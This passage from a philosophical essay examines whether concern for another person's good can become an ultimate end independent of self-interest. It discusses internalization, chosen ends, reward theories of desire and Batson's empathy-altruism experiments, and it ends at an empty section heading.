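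The mother might pay for her son's groceries for years without thinking about her own interests. Then he asks her to sell her house. The request is unusual, she has lost money on him before, and she sees other women her age living more comfortably. Pettit says signals like these can set off the alarm. She now thinks about her own future and probably says no. But she may still say yes, which is consistent with Pettit's account because he allows for self-sacrifice and says that people's thresholds vary.

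If she refuses, self-interest has stopped her from helping this time, but that doesn't mean it was why she helped with the groceries. Anyone who cares about more than one thing sometimes has to choose between them. A mother who wouldn't sell her house for her son may also refuse to sell it for her own amusement.

Pettit suggests that standby self-interest might explain why a pattern of behaviour survives disturbances without explaining why it began or what keeps it going from day to day. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't start the ball or keep it moving, and if nothing disturbs it, they never touch it. But they would push it back if it began to drift, so they explain why its path is so dependable.

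Steady behaviour can hide a change of motive. Suppose a mother who buys her son's groceries loses her affection for him. She thinks of cutting him off, but realises she would lose the company of her grandchildren, so she keeps buying the groceries. She now helps him out of self-interest rather than love, though nobody watching would notice a difference. That self-interest may have played no part in her help before.

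Pettit cites some two thousand years of political thought about temptation as evidence that people usually heed the alarm. That is a reasonable basis for designing institutions, but he himself says the issue is wholly empirical, and received opinion can't establish how often people ignore the alarm. If he is right, many people will sacrifice only so much for others. Their concern could still be real below that limit, and the limit doesn't imply that their concern would fade if helping stopped being pleasant. A mother may make enormous sacrifices and find them satisfying, or do small favours that require no sacrifice and give her no pleasure.

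### Pleasures that depend on already caring

The mother could enjoy some of her rewards, such as the neighbours' praise, even if she didn't love her son. But she wouldn't be overjoyed at his recovery unless she cared whether he recovered. LaFollette says that fulfilling an interest in someone else satisfies a person because she has that interest, and that the satisfaction isn't why she has it. It may seem strange to call this satisfaction a self-regarding support for the mother's love, since she feels it only because she loves him.

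Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, distinguishes wanting something as a means from being rewarded for wanting it. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and wanting this gives him a warm feeling, whether or not he believes it will.

Sober and Wilson compared people who help for the good feelings it gives them to a heroin addict who can get his drug only by helping others. Nobody would call the addict an altruist. Brunero answers that the addict helps because he believes it will get him heroin, whereas Barry's warm feeling may simply be an effect of his concern. If so, the fact that Barry gets the feeling doesn't show that he helps in order to get it.

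This is right about Barry but doesn't cover everyone. Brunero suggests that only very odd people would be guided by beliefs about such rewards, but it is not odd to help a friend because you know you will feel guilty if you don't. Someone whose only reason for helping was to avoid that guilt would be in the addict's position. Her guilt might show, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that she cared about something besides her own comfort, but she might have cared about doing her duty rather than about her friend's good.

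Brunero also considers an egoist who says that Barry has a desire about his own desire, in that he wants to have it for the sake of the warm feeling. Brunero objects that a desire about one's own desires is self-directed by definition, so the egoist's claim rules out altruism without any evidence. A simpler answer is that Barry could still care about his father as an end even if he wanted to care about him for the sake of the feeling, just as the tennis player came to love the game after setting out to love it in order to win.

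Such pleasures may still support the concern they come from. A fire produces heat, but it goes out if the heat escapes too fast. Similarly, the mother's love may make her son's good days a pleasure to her, and that pleasure may keep her loving him through the bad ones. The pleasure benefits her, so it counts as a self-regarding reward. If her love would fade without it, her love lacks independence of support.

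This dependence is unusual, however, because no one else can give her this pleasure in exchange for something different, and she can't get it by neglecting her son to do something more enjoyable. Her love would also survive the loss of praise, money and gratitude, which is most of what her son needs to know if he relies on her. He would have more to fear if her support depended on the neighbours' praise.

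If imagined satisfaction counts too, a concern might sustain itself almost indefinitely. The mother enjoys the thought of her son doing well because she wants him to do well, and the enjoyment strengthens the desire. Garson would still say that her desire depends on pleasure. But it might survive the loss of every reward that anyone could take away from her, and then it would be hard to distinguish from the autonomous love that Allport described. Thoughts of her son may also become so painful that she avoids them, and her desire could then weaken.

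If Carruthers is right that pleasure is part of wanting something, a mother may be unable to want her son to be well without finding the thought of it attractive. Taking away that pleasure would then take away the desire itself. This wouldn't show that her love depends on self-interest, because the same would be true of every desire, including one for a cup of tea. The strict test for independence of support makes sense for rewards that can be separated from caring, such as praise, company and relief from guilt, but it may make no sense for the pleasure that is part of caring itself.

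LaFollette says that egoists overlook how a person comes to share in someone else's happiness. She gets satisfaction from his good only because she first developed an interest in him that wasn't an interest in herself. Satisfaction may explain why that interest lasts, but it can't explain how it began.

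## How might another person's good become an end? Internalization, chosen ends and learned desires

If a mother's satisfaction at her son's recovery depends on her already caring about him, something else has to explain how she came to care. John Stuart Mill explained it by association, but he said little about how association could produce concern for a particular person. Later writers have proposed more definite mechanisms. Psychologists have studied how people adopt values that others first pressed on them. Some philosophers and economists have argued that a self-interested person can have good reason to acquire ends that aren't self-interested. Others, drawing on neuroscience, have suggested that wanting something as an end is having a brain that treats it as a reward, and brains can learn to treat new things as rewards.

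### A child who is told to share

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes acting willingly from acting under pressure. The theory places motivation on a continuum, with tangible rewards and punishments at the controlled end and interest, enjoyment and personal values at the autonomous end (Pavey, Greitemeyer and Sparks, 2012). Internalization is the process by which a person adopts as their own a rule or value first imposed from outside, and it moves a motive towards the autonomous end. Deci and Ryan distinguish four kinds of regulation along the way.

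Suppose parents tell a five-year-old girl to share her toy trains with her brother. Under external regulation, she shares to get a sticker or avoid a scolding, and she takes the trains back when her parents leave the room. Under introjected regulation, she shares even when nobody is watching, because she would feel ashamed of keeping all the trains and feels proud when she hands one over. She has absorbed the rule without quite agreeing with it. Under identified regulation, she thinks sharing is worthwhile, perhaps because it's fair for her brother to have a turn. Under integrated regulation, this value fits with the other things she cares about, such as being a good friend, and sharing rarely feels like a concession. She needn't go through all four in order, since she might see the point of sharing the first time somebody explains it.

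Deci and Ryan think people internalize values more fully when those around them support three basic psychological needs: to act willingly, to be capable, and to be close to others. The girl should come to endorse sharing more readily if her parents explain why her brother is upset and let her choose which train to lend than if they threaten her.

The shame and pride behind introjected regulation are feelings about oneself, even though the change from external to introjected regulation can look like the beginning of concern for others. A girl who shares to avoid feeling ashamed is looking after her own peace of mind, as Lincoln said he was doing when he rescued the piglets.

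Full integration doesn't guarantee concern for others either. In this theory, an "autonomous" motive is one that the person endorses, and people can endorse almost anything. A man may wholeheartedly want to be rich. As an adult, the girl may endorse sharing because she has concluded that generous people have easier lives, or because she wants to be a generous woman. In contrast, the mother of an addict may want his recovery as an end and still feel that her love is a burden she would gladly be rid of. Her motive has independence of aim, although Deci and Ryan wouldn't call it fully autonomous. (Allport used the word differently again.)

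So internalization can produce concern for her brother only if the girl internalizes something about him. She could make a rule about trains her own without his happiness becoming one of her ends. She might also come to help him willingly through empathy. Pavey and colleagues propose that empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need, activates autonomous motivation to help. If so, seeing her brother cry might make her want to comfort him before she has internalized much about sharing. But empathy rather than internalization would then be directing her towards his good.

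### What willing helpers get from helping

In 2010 Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan published four studies of helping. In one, people kept diaries of the help they gave and how they felt. In an experiment, some participants chose how much money to give another person, while the researchers told others how much to give. The remaining studies involved pairs of helpers and recipients. Helpers tended to feel better after helping willingly than after helping under pressure, and recipients also benefited more from willing help.

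Weinstein and Ryan argued that helping willingly improves the helper's well-being because it satisfies needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. *The Benefits of Benevolence* (2016) compared this explanation with another, that the sense of being able to give is good for people in itself. Its first study used answers from 335 people online to develop a measure of that sense, and its second surveyed another 332 to compare possible explanations for the link between helping and well-being.

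On either explanation, willing helpers benefit more from helping than reluctant ones do, so these studies can't show that autonomous helping has independence of support. They may even suggest why it would last, since a helper who no longer gets stickers still enjoys feeling capable and close to someone. The theory gives good reason to expect internalized helping to continue without supervision, but it doesn't imply that the helping would continue if it no longer met any of the helper's needs.

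People who help out of guilt seem to benefit less from helping. Gebauer (2008), in *Pleasure and pressure based prosocial motivation*, distinguished people who help because they enjoy it from people who help because they feel they must. Pressure-based motivation was unrelated to life satisfaction, self-esteem or positive feelings, and was associated with more negative feelings. This doesn't show that people driven by guilt help for something other than their own good. Someone who pays a debt to avoid prison also gets little joy from it, and her motive is still self-regarding.

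Recipients also notice the difference. In three studies, Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan (2010), *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience*, had people read descriptions of being helped, with signs that the helper was acting either willingly or out of introjected pressure. Readers felt more grateful to the willing helper. But a willing helper may care about the person she helps or may just enjoy helping, and comparing willing helpers with pressured ones doesn't distinguish these motives.

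### Do moral exemplars want power for other people's sake?

Research on people with outstanding moral records comes closer to the question of aim. It often distinguishes "agency", promoting oneself through things like power and achievement, from "communion", promoting the good of others. In an overview of this research, Walker (2023) asks whether such people manage to combine these apparently opposed motives when helping others requires great personal sacrifice.

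Jeremy Frimer, Lawrence Walker and colleagues (2011) interviewed 25 Canadians who had received a national award for extraordinary volunteering, and 25 people with similar backgrounds who had not. The award winners talked more about both agency and communion, and were more likely to bring the two together. The following year, Frimer's group analysed speeches and interviews by 30 influential public figures, 15 of whom experts had rated as highly moral and 15 lower. The highly rated figures typically presented power as a means of helping others, while the lower-rated figures tended to present it as a means to more power or achievement.

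These exemplars describe their own advancement as a means to the good of others, which is the reverse of what egoists claim. A hospital manager of this kind might want a promotion so that she can change the appointment system, and want to change the system so that patients don't have to wait in pain.

Walker and Frimer (2015), in *Developmental Trajectories of Agency and Communion*, examined how this order might develop. They interviewed 140 Canadians in four age groups, from children to people in middle adulthood, and asked what each person's goals were for. Agency was the most common means at every age. It was also the dominant final goal among the youngest, but it was less dominant in the older groups and no longer dominant in middle adulthood. Older participants more often described agency as a means to communal goals.

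We would expect this pattern if people often start by wanting success for themselves and later come to want it for others. But Walker and Frimer compared different people at different ages, so they didn't observe anyone making this change. The middle-aged participants may have differed from the children in other ways, such as being better at giving a respectable account of themselves. It is also hard to tell why a person's chain of reasons ends where it does. The hospital manager may stop at her patients because she wants nothing further, or because she hasn't noticed that she also wants their gratitude.

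Frimer and his colleagues described the award winners' outlook as "enlightened self-interest", since the winners found personal fulfilment in advancing the interests of others. People who find fulfilment this way can still value the good of others as an end. But because the award winners had arranged their lives so that what was good for others also fulfilled them, the interviews couldn't show whether their concern was independent of that support, or what they would do if helping others stopped being fulfilling.

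### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Someone may also acquire an end because she has a reason to want a new one. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) gives the example of Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to do something. She decides to become a surgeon because this would give her the career she wants. She chooses this end because she needs one, but she later pursues surgery for its own sake rather than to meet that need.

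Schmidtz calls Kate's original goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. If Kate had instead become a surgeon only as a means to an ordinary goal such as prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But if she wanted a career and now has one, she no longer has to pursue that goal. It would return only if she rejected surgery and had to look for something else.

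In *Reasons for Altruism* (2008), Schmidtz applies the idea to concern for others. A person who can reflect on her life needs some reason to go on with it, and caring about other people would give her more reasons than caring only about herself. So a self-interested person can have a self-interested reason to develop concern for others, provided she is secure enough to think beyond immediate survival.

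She won't get this benefit if she treats other people only as a way to make her life more interesting, because she would then have gained new means but no new ends. Schmidtz says the new concerns "must take on lives of their own". He also points out that someone might teach herself to like vegetables because she cares about her health, much as Railton's tennis player learned to love the game in order to win.

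Nobody can simply decide to care, but Schmidtz thinks people can gradually change their characters through what they do. Each act makes similar acts a little easier, and a pattern of acts can turn into a commitment. He distinguishes commitments from habits. Kate may have a habit of checking her mailbox twice a day without being committed to it. She may be committed to standing by her husband if the police arrest him for drunk driving, although she has never had to. Like Mill's settled purposes, a commitment can guide her where she has no routine.

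A critic could say that Kate's need for a career never went away, and that she operates on patients to satisfy it. Schmidtz replies with the example of a parked car. He always values his car, but he pursues it only if the brake fails and it rolls downhill. Likewise, Kate can still value having a career without pursuing that as her goal when she operates. He adds that he may have once cultivated his love of writing to help his career, but he finds it implausible that he couldn't still want to write after he retires.

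This reply shows that the change is possible, but Schmidtz says it is an empirical matter whether people's reasons for choosing an end differ from their later reasons for pursuing it. A lonely widower might start visiting a hospital patient because his evenings are empty. If he remarries and his evenings fill up, his original reason is gone. If he had wanted only to fill the time, he should be content to stop. If he still makes room for the patient and is troubled when she gets worse, his visits look much more like Kate's surgery than like a way to pass an evening.

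Railton's sophisticated hedonist also comes to care about others for the sake of his own happiness, but his happiness remains a condition of his behaviour. Schmidtz's account doesn't need this condition. He says it would be irrational to develop commitments that regularly lead to self-sacrifice, but once a person has a commitment, she must decide what to do as someone who has it. A soldier who came to care about his comrades because it enriched his life may one day prefer to die for them. It would have been foolish to seek that outcome, but he accepted only a small risk of it.

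The account therefore clearly explains how acquired concern can have independence of aim, but it gives less assurance of independence of support. The widower has a reason to help the patient now that he cares about her, but that doesn't guarantee he will go on caring. Schmidtz says that all interests, including self-interest, grow and fade and need maintenance. If the visits became entirely miserable, the widower's concern might fade even though he had never made them for enjoyment.

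A need for something to live for also doesn't have to lead to love. Schmidtz admits that people have committed vandalism and gone to war because they had nothing else to do, and that some people could live full lives without caring about anyone else. He thinks most people would find less to live for in any self-regarding project than in other people. That seems plausible, but it better explains why concern for others is worth having than how people acquire it. The explanation of how they acquire it depends mostly on habituation, and practice alone might produce a routine without concern.

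### Why it might pay to be sincerely honest

The economist Robert Frank offers a different self-interested reason for acquiring a conscience. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) considers situations in which people would all do better if they could bind themselves to do something that will later look unattractive. A kidnapper might prefer to free his victim, for example, but the victim can't credibly promise not to go to the police. In such cases, a person whose feelings would make her keep a promise has an advantage if others can tell she has them. Being known as someone who blushes when she lies can therefore be very useful to her, even though blushing is embarrassing when she is caught.

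Prospect magazine describes Frank's example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could exaggerate what the food cost, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each expects the other to cheat whenever it pays, they may never open the restaurant, and both would miss out on the profits.

The argument requires people to be good enough at judging character. Suppose an honest partner earns $40,000 a year, a successful cheat earns $60,000, and someone whom nobody will work with earns $20,000. If potential partners see through a calculating person with probability *p*, she can expect to earn $60,000 − $40,000*p*. This is less than an honest person's $40,000 only if *p* is greater than one half. If *p* is lower than that, she earns more by pretending to be honest than by being honest. This calculation favors honesty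 by assuming that honest people always find honest partners.

Honesty can benefit someone only if it holds even when cheating would benefit them more. If the bookkeeper's honesty vanished as soon as she found a safe way to steal, it wouldn't solve the cook's problem. Frank's argument therefore favours a motive that survives the loss of a particular reward. But that motive might not survive the loss of honesty's general advantage. If the bookkeeper moved to a town where nobody could recognise honesty, or where everyone cheated, she might slowly become more calculating. The argument explains why a conscience that withstands temptation would be useful, but it doesn't explain why that conscience would last for ever without any return.

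It also leaves the bookkeeper's aim open. She may want her friend to do well, or she may dread the guilt she would feel if she stole from him. The cook can trust her in either case, as long as the guilt is strong and reliable. Schmidtz distinguishes concern for people, which is about how life is treating them, from respect, which is about how we are treating them. A bookkeeper who never steals shows respect at most, since she might not mind if a fire she didn't start ruined the cook.

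### When another person's good is itself the reward

Schmidtz and Frank say little about what changes in a person's mind when a means becomes an end. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed an answer in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire*. They treat intrinsic desires, their term for ultimate ones, as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act and also affect feelings, attention and learning. On their theory, wanting something as an end means that the brain's learning system treats it as a reward.

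"Reward" has a technical meaning here. As Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains, something is a reward if it triggers a particular kind of learning. As in the model of habit that Gęsiarz and Crockett favour, the brain keeps comparing the reward it expected with the reward it receives:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If a learner expects 2 units of reward and receives 5, the signal is +3, and whatever led to the reward becomes more valuable and more likely to influence behaviour. If the learner expects 5 and receives nothing, the signal is −5, and that value falls. When the reward matches the expectation, the signal is zero and the value stays the same.

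In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan is learning to dance. His partner moves towards him, he steps back at the right moment, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step again. The theory implies that he wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as her approval.

The theory also distinguishes desire from habit. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he has no desire for the radios to be on, because a disposition to do something isn't enough for a desire. By the same reasoning, if the mother in Allport's example helps her son only from habit, she has no desire to help him.

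If she does want her son to be well as an end, her brain treats his being well as a reward. This doesn't make her desire self-regarding, because the reward is a fact about him, and calling it a reward means only that it drives learning. She also doesn't have to want any pleasure. In Schroeder's view, the brain's reward signal normally causes pleasure, so pleasure is a result of getting what one wants. But Garson thinks pleasure keeps the desire going.

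*Three Faces of Desire*, a critical review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that a representation counts as an intrinsic desire only if it can keep producing reward signals without a continuing association with other things. This condition is close to Allport's idea and gives independence of support a fairly precise meaning. If the mother's brain responds to signs that her son is well only because they once predicted praise, the response should weaken when the praise stops, but it needn't weaken if her brain responds to his being well in its own right.

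The difficulty is explaining how her brain could get from the first condition to the second. In an experiment that Pober describes, monkeys received apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, the learning signal came when they got the juice. After training, it came when they saw the light, because the light now predicted juice. But a response learned in this way should undergo extinction if the juice stops coming.

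So association can give something new value without making it an end. Schroeder holds that existing intrinsic desires can produce new ones through reinforcement. Pober notes that learned signals can become intrinsically desired, and cites later work by Railton to explain how. But the basic learning rule doesn't by itself explain why a signal would keep its value after it stopped predicting anything. The reward theory gives a better account of what the mother's love would be than of how her fear of the neighbours turned into it.

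Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original reward theory of desire implies that she already wanted frog legs, or wanted something they turned out to provide, such as the taste of chicken. Pober finds it more natural to say that she formed a new desire. He therefore holds that to desire something is for the reward system to expect it to be rewarding, before the person gets it. His main argument is that desires move people to pursue things, and a response that occurs only once they have those things comes too late to do this.

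The two versions explain the mother's desire differently. Suppose she expects nothing from her baby except work, but her reward system responds strongly when he recovers from a fever. On the original theory, she may already have had a desire for his good, or for children to be well, that her resentment had hidden from her. On Pober's version, she acquires the desire as her reward system learns to expect something good from signs that he is well. Even then, her old fears needn't have been what made his recovery rewarding.

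The neuroscience is also less settled than the theory requires. The review points out that the dopamine cells Schroeder relies on respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that 14 percent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain. It also objects that Schroeder treats a hungry child's desire for a bread roll as instrumental, because the desire comes and goes with appetite. On his account, the child wants blood sugar and other bodily levels to stay near their set points, and wants this as an end. It would be strange to say that this is all a child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. If the theory can be wrong about the end in so simple a case, it might also wrongly count a mother's love as a means of keeping some internal state in balance.

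When a girl gives her brother one of her toy trains and he smiles, her brain may produce a learning signal because he is happy, or because his smile shows that he is pleased with her. Either response will make her more likely to share, but only the first would give her a reason to be glad when somebody else gives him a train.

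## What test could tell independent concern from concealed self-interest?

Watching the girl hand over a train won't show whether she wants her brother to be happy or wants him to be pleased with her. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) gives the example of Omar, who warns a stranger, Kima, that the floor ahead is slippery. Omar would give the same warning whether he simply wanted Kima not to fall, wanted to avoid the guilt he would feel if she did, or wanted to feel good about having warned her.

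Even help that badly harms the helper doesn't settle whether the concern behind it is independent of self-interest. David Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies, and he asked what self-interest she could have had in view. An egoist can answer that she nursed the child to avoid that grief. This answer is strained, but nothing in the story rules it out.

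Asking people about their motives doesn't settle the question either. Francis Hutcheson said that an honest farmer will tell you he loves his children with no thought of any good to himself. The farmer may be sincere but wrong. Psychologists generally agree that people can't reliably report many of their own motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people look inward and report finding only self-interest. Learning that the farmer enjoys looking after his children doesn't help, since the enjoyment could be his goal or a by-product of getting what he wanted for them.

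A better method is to vary a particular reward for helping and see whether the helping changes too. The reward has to be specific, because an egoist who says only that people help "for something" hasn't predicted anything.

### Four changes and their predicted effects

Suppose the mother in Allport's example pays her grown son's rent every month, and he thanks her warmly. The table lists her predicted behavior after each of four changes, for each of the four conditions she might be in. These predictions assume that nothing else about her changes and that any concern she has for him is strong enough to outweigh the cost of the rent.

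| Her condition | She learns that helping no longer pays | The reward stops without notice, over many occasions | An easier route to the same reward appears | Helping no longer benefits him, but the reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His good is a means | Stops | Stops once she realises | Takes the easier route | Keeps paying |
| His good is an end that satisfaction sustains | Keeps paying at first | Gradually stops caring | Keeps paying | Stops paying and looks for another way to help |
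| She pays from habit | Keeps paying at first | Gradually stops paying | Keeps paying at first | Keeps paying |
| His good is an end that needs no reward | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Stops paying and looks for another way to help |

For the first change, suppose her son tells her he will never thank her again, and she believes him. This takes away her reason for paying if she was after his thanks, but not if she wants him to have a home. If she pays out of habit, she should also keep paying for a while, because the landlord's bill triggers the habit and the bill still comes.

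In the second case, her son stops thanking her without announcing it. A mother who helped in order to be thanked has to work out what has happened. She may put the first few silences down to his being busy and go on helping for some time. She could go on forever if she has a belief that no evidence can shift, like the parent Stich imagined. A habit weakens as each reward turns out slightly worse than expected. If her concern is an end that satisfaction sustains, Slote's test of extinction requires removing every satisfaction, including her pleasure in picturing him safe at home, because the desire might survive on whatever was left. Helping eventually fades in three of the four conditions, so seeing it fade can't tell us which of the three she was in.

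The third change might be to add a lonely neighbour who would be just as warm and grateful for an occasional cup of tea. A mother who wants gratitude should prefer the tea, which is cheaper, but one who wants her son to have a home can't get that from the neighbour. A mother who pays from habit should carry on until tea with the neighbour has built up a history of reward, because habit doesn't involve comparing the results of different actions.

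Finally, suppose she discovers that her son is gambling the money away, though he thanks her as warmly as ever. If she wants his good as an end, she should stop giving him money and try something else, such as paying the landlord directly. If she wants thanks, she has no reason to change anything. Habit would also keep her paying whether or not he benefits, since the bill still arrives and he still thanks her. A mother who paid for months without thanks might look devoted, but this last change could show that she was only following a routine.

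No single change can identify concern that has both kinds of independence. The last change shows whether she is aiming at his good, but only the second can show whether that aim needs support.

The last two changes separate her son's good from thanks, but they can't separate it from her relief at knowing he is safe, as long as she knows the facts. An egoist who says she helps for this relief will predict, as an altruist would, that she ignores the neighbour and stops funding the gambling. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to offer her the relief without her son's safety, perhaps by making her forget about him.

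### The logic of easy escape

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson has made the main attempt to run such tests. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy for a person in need produces an ultimate desire to benefit that person. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate, softhearted or tender towards someone who is suffering, and contrasts it with personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

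Psychologists already had good evidence that people help more when they feel empathy. But empathy might be unpleasant, and people might help in order to get rid of it. Batson saw that someone upset by the sight of suffering could get the same relief more easily by leaving, as in the third column of the table. If empathic people want to end their own discomfort, they should help less when it is easy to leave. If they want to end the other person's suffering, they should help as often as before, because leaving doesn't end it.

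In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched what they thought was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine, trying to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and an assistant running the session wondered whether the observer might be willing to take her place.

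The experimenters varied two things. They told some participants that if they refused they could go, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they gave each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some saw answers very like their own, which tends to increase empathy, and the rest saw very different ones. These were the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

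| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine unlike the participant) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine like the participant) | 91% | 82% |

The women with low empathy behaved as if they mainly wanted to stop watching. Most of them took Elaine's place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but few did so when they could leave. This shows that the chance to leave was a real temptation. The women with high empathy were at least as willing to help when they could leave as when they had to keep watching.

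There were only eleven women in each group, so one person's decision changed a percentage by nine points. But Batson's team ran six experiments of this type, with two kinds of need and two ways of making escape easy or hard, and most of them produced the same pattern. In the exception, the experimenters said that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and participants who felt strong empathy helped less when they could leave. Batson had expected this, because an ultimate desire to help someone can be weaker than the desire to avoid severe pain. That is reasonable, but it means that when helping required a large sacrifice, continued helping would support his hypothesis and a drop in helping wouldn't count against it.

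In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder's main objection to Batson's escape experiments is that they assume people will stop thinking about someone's suffering once they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents this objection. The women who felt for Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her after they left the building. If so, leaving was not an easier way to get peace of mind than helping, and an egoist would also predict that they would help. The encyclopedia gives the example of walking away from your own mother when she is in grave distress, which hardly anyone would expect to make them feel better.

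In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this objection by leading some participants, but not others, to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping among those who expected to forget. This is close to the test the mother's case seemed to need, because these participants could expect relief without anyone being helped. The test depends on participants believing an unusual promise, but it is the best answer so far to the claim that empathic people help only to stop feeling bad.

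### Disapproval, guilt and praise

Even a person who can leave the room might help because she expects others to disapprove if she doesn't, and to disapprove more when the case is pitiful. Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested this in 1986 with a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold. Participants read two notes in which Janet said she was hoping to find a friend. The experimenters asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. Participants then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

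For half of the participants, the decision was secret. They returned their answers in sealed envelopes to a professor who, as far as they knew, had not read Janet's notes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. The other half expected both Janet and the experimenter to know what they decided. Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, even when nobody would know if they refused.

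People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when no one else knows they refused. In studies published in 1988, Batson's group gave some participants a good excuse for refusing, for instance by telling them that most people asked before them had said no. An excuse should make refusing more comfortable, and it did reduce helping among people with little empathy, but it made much less difference among those with a lot.

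In another of the 1988 studies, participants named the ink colours of words while deciding whether to help. People are slower to name the colour of a word that relates to something on their minds. Among participants who felt high empathy, those who helped were slower on words about the other person's need, but not on words such as "guilt" or "praise". This suggests that they were concerned for the other person rather than with avoiding guilt or gaining praise, though people can want something without thinking about it at the time.

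The same group also tested whether empathic people help for the credit. Participants expected to be able to spare someone from electric shocks, but some then learned that the person would escape the shocks anyway. Anyone who wanted credit should have been disappointed. Participants with high empathy were about as pleased as if they had spared the person themselves, as we would expect if they wanted the person to be well. A defender of egoism could still say that they wanted the pleasure of seeing the person relieved, whoever was responsible.

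### Mood, and sadness about someone in particular

Robert Cialdini, another American social psychologist, proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, they should help less when something else would cheer them up as much. Results his group reported in 1987 seemed to fit this prediction. Empathic participants helped less if praise or money had already lifted their mood, or if they had taken a pill that supposedly kept their mood from changing for a while. In later experiments, which May describes, psychologists led people to expect something that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. This did not reduce helping among empathic participants.

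An experiment by John Dovidio and his colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants heard about a young woman with two quite different problems and took her perspective on one of them. They became more willing to help her, but only with that problem. If they had just wanted to feel better by doing a good deed, helping with the other problem should have worked almost as well.

Sober and Wilson replied that sadness is usually about something in particular. A person who is sad about Elaine may know that chocolate or a comedy won't cure her sadness, and may help Elaine because only that will. Batson dismissed this as a restatement of the escape explanation. May thinks Batson was wrong, because someone who expects her sadness to linger has no reason to leave, so Sober and Wilson's hypothesis doesn't predict that easy escape will reduce helping.

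May replies differently, by asking what such a person ultimately wants. She may want to feel normal again, and believe that only helping Elaine will achieve it. Or she may want, more specifically, to feel better as a result of Elaine being helped. May argues that neither version is enough to support egoism.

May classifies desires that involve both oneself and another person by whose benefit they require. Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she enjoys it. He can get what he wants if only he benefits, so his desire is egoistic. Nate wants to be the one who rescues Brenda from under a car, and Liz wants a game of tennis that she and Tracy will both enjoy. Their desires are not egoistic, because Nate can't get what he wants unless Brenda benefits, and Liz can't unless Tracy does. By the same test, an ultimate desire that includes Elaine's being helped isn't egoistic,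 even if it also includes the helper's own relief.

This account also applies to the mother who wants to be the one who rescues her son. If she wants this as an end, and would count it as a success only if he was better off, her desire is partly for his good. But May's argument does not rule out the simpler possibility that she wants only to feel normal and sees helping him as the way to do it. That motive is plainly egoistic, and the evidence against it has to come from experiments like Stocks's, in which people expected the sadness to go away by itself.

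### Does empathy erase the difference between self and other?

In 1997 Cialdini and his colleagues raised a more radical objection. They suggested that people who take another person's perspective, or feel close to that person, come to see him or her as partly themselves. If the boundary between the two disappears, helping the other person is no more altruistic than helping oneself. The researchers measured this "oneness" by asking participants which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. In three studies, they reported, oneness accounted for helping and empathy did not contribute independently.

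The objection that helping is self-interested because the helper has merged with the other person depends on what people mean when they choose a pair of overlapping circles to describe a relationship. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she and the woman of seventy are the same person. Twins may be alike in every respect and still be two people, so one who gives the other a kidney hasn't given it to herself. Merging would make helping self-interested only if it meant being the same person, as the woman is at thirty and at seventy. Feeling close or similar to someone isn't evidence of that.

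According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May argues that someone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, May also considers the weaker claim that empathic people merely blur the boundary between themselves and others. He replies that their behaviour should then be blurred too, and it isn't. The women who offered to take Elaine's shocks knew whose arm the electrodes would be on, since otherwise they would have had no reason to think that changing places would spare her anything.

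I think this answers the claim that helping others is really helping oneself, but Cialdini's data also raised the possibility that empathy did not cause the helping. Batson and his colleagues pointed to problems in Cialdini's methods and ran two experiments designed to avoid them, in which empathy did contribute. Even if empathy had not caused the helping, egoism would not have followed, because a feeling of closeness could lead someone to desire another person's good for its own sake just as well as tenderness could.

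### What the list of rivals leaves out

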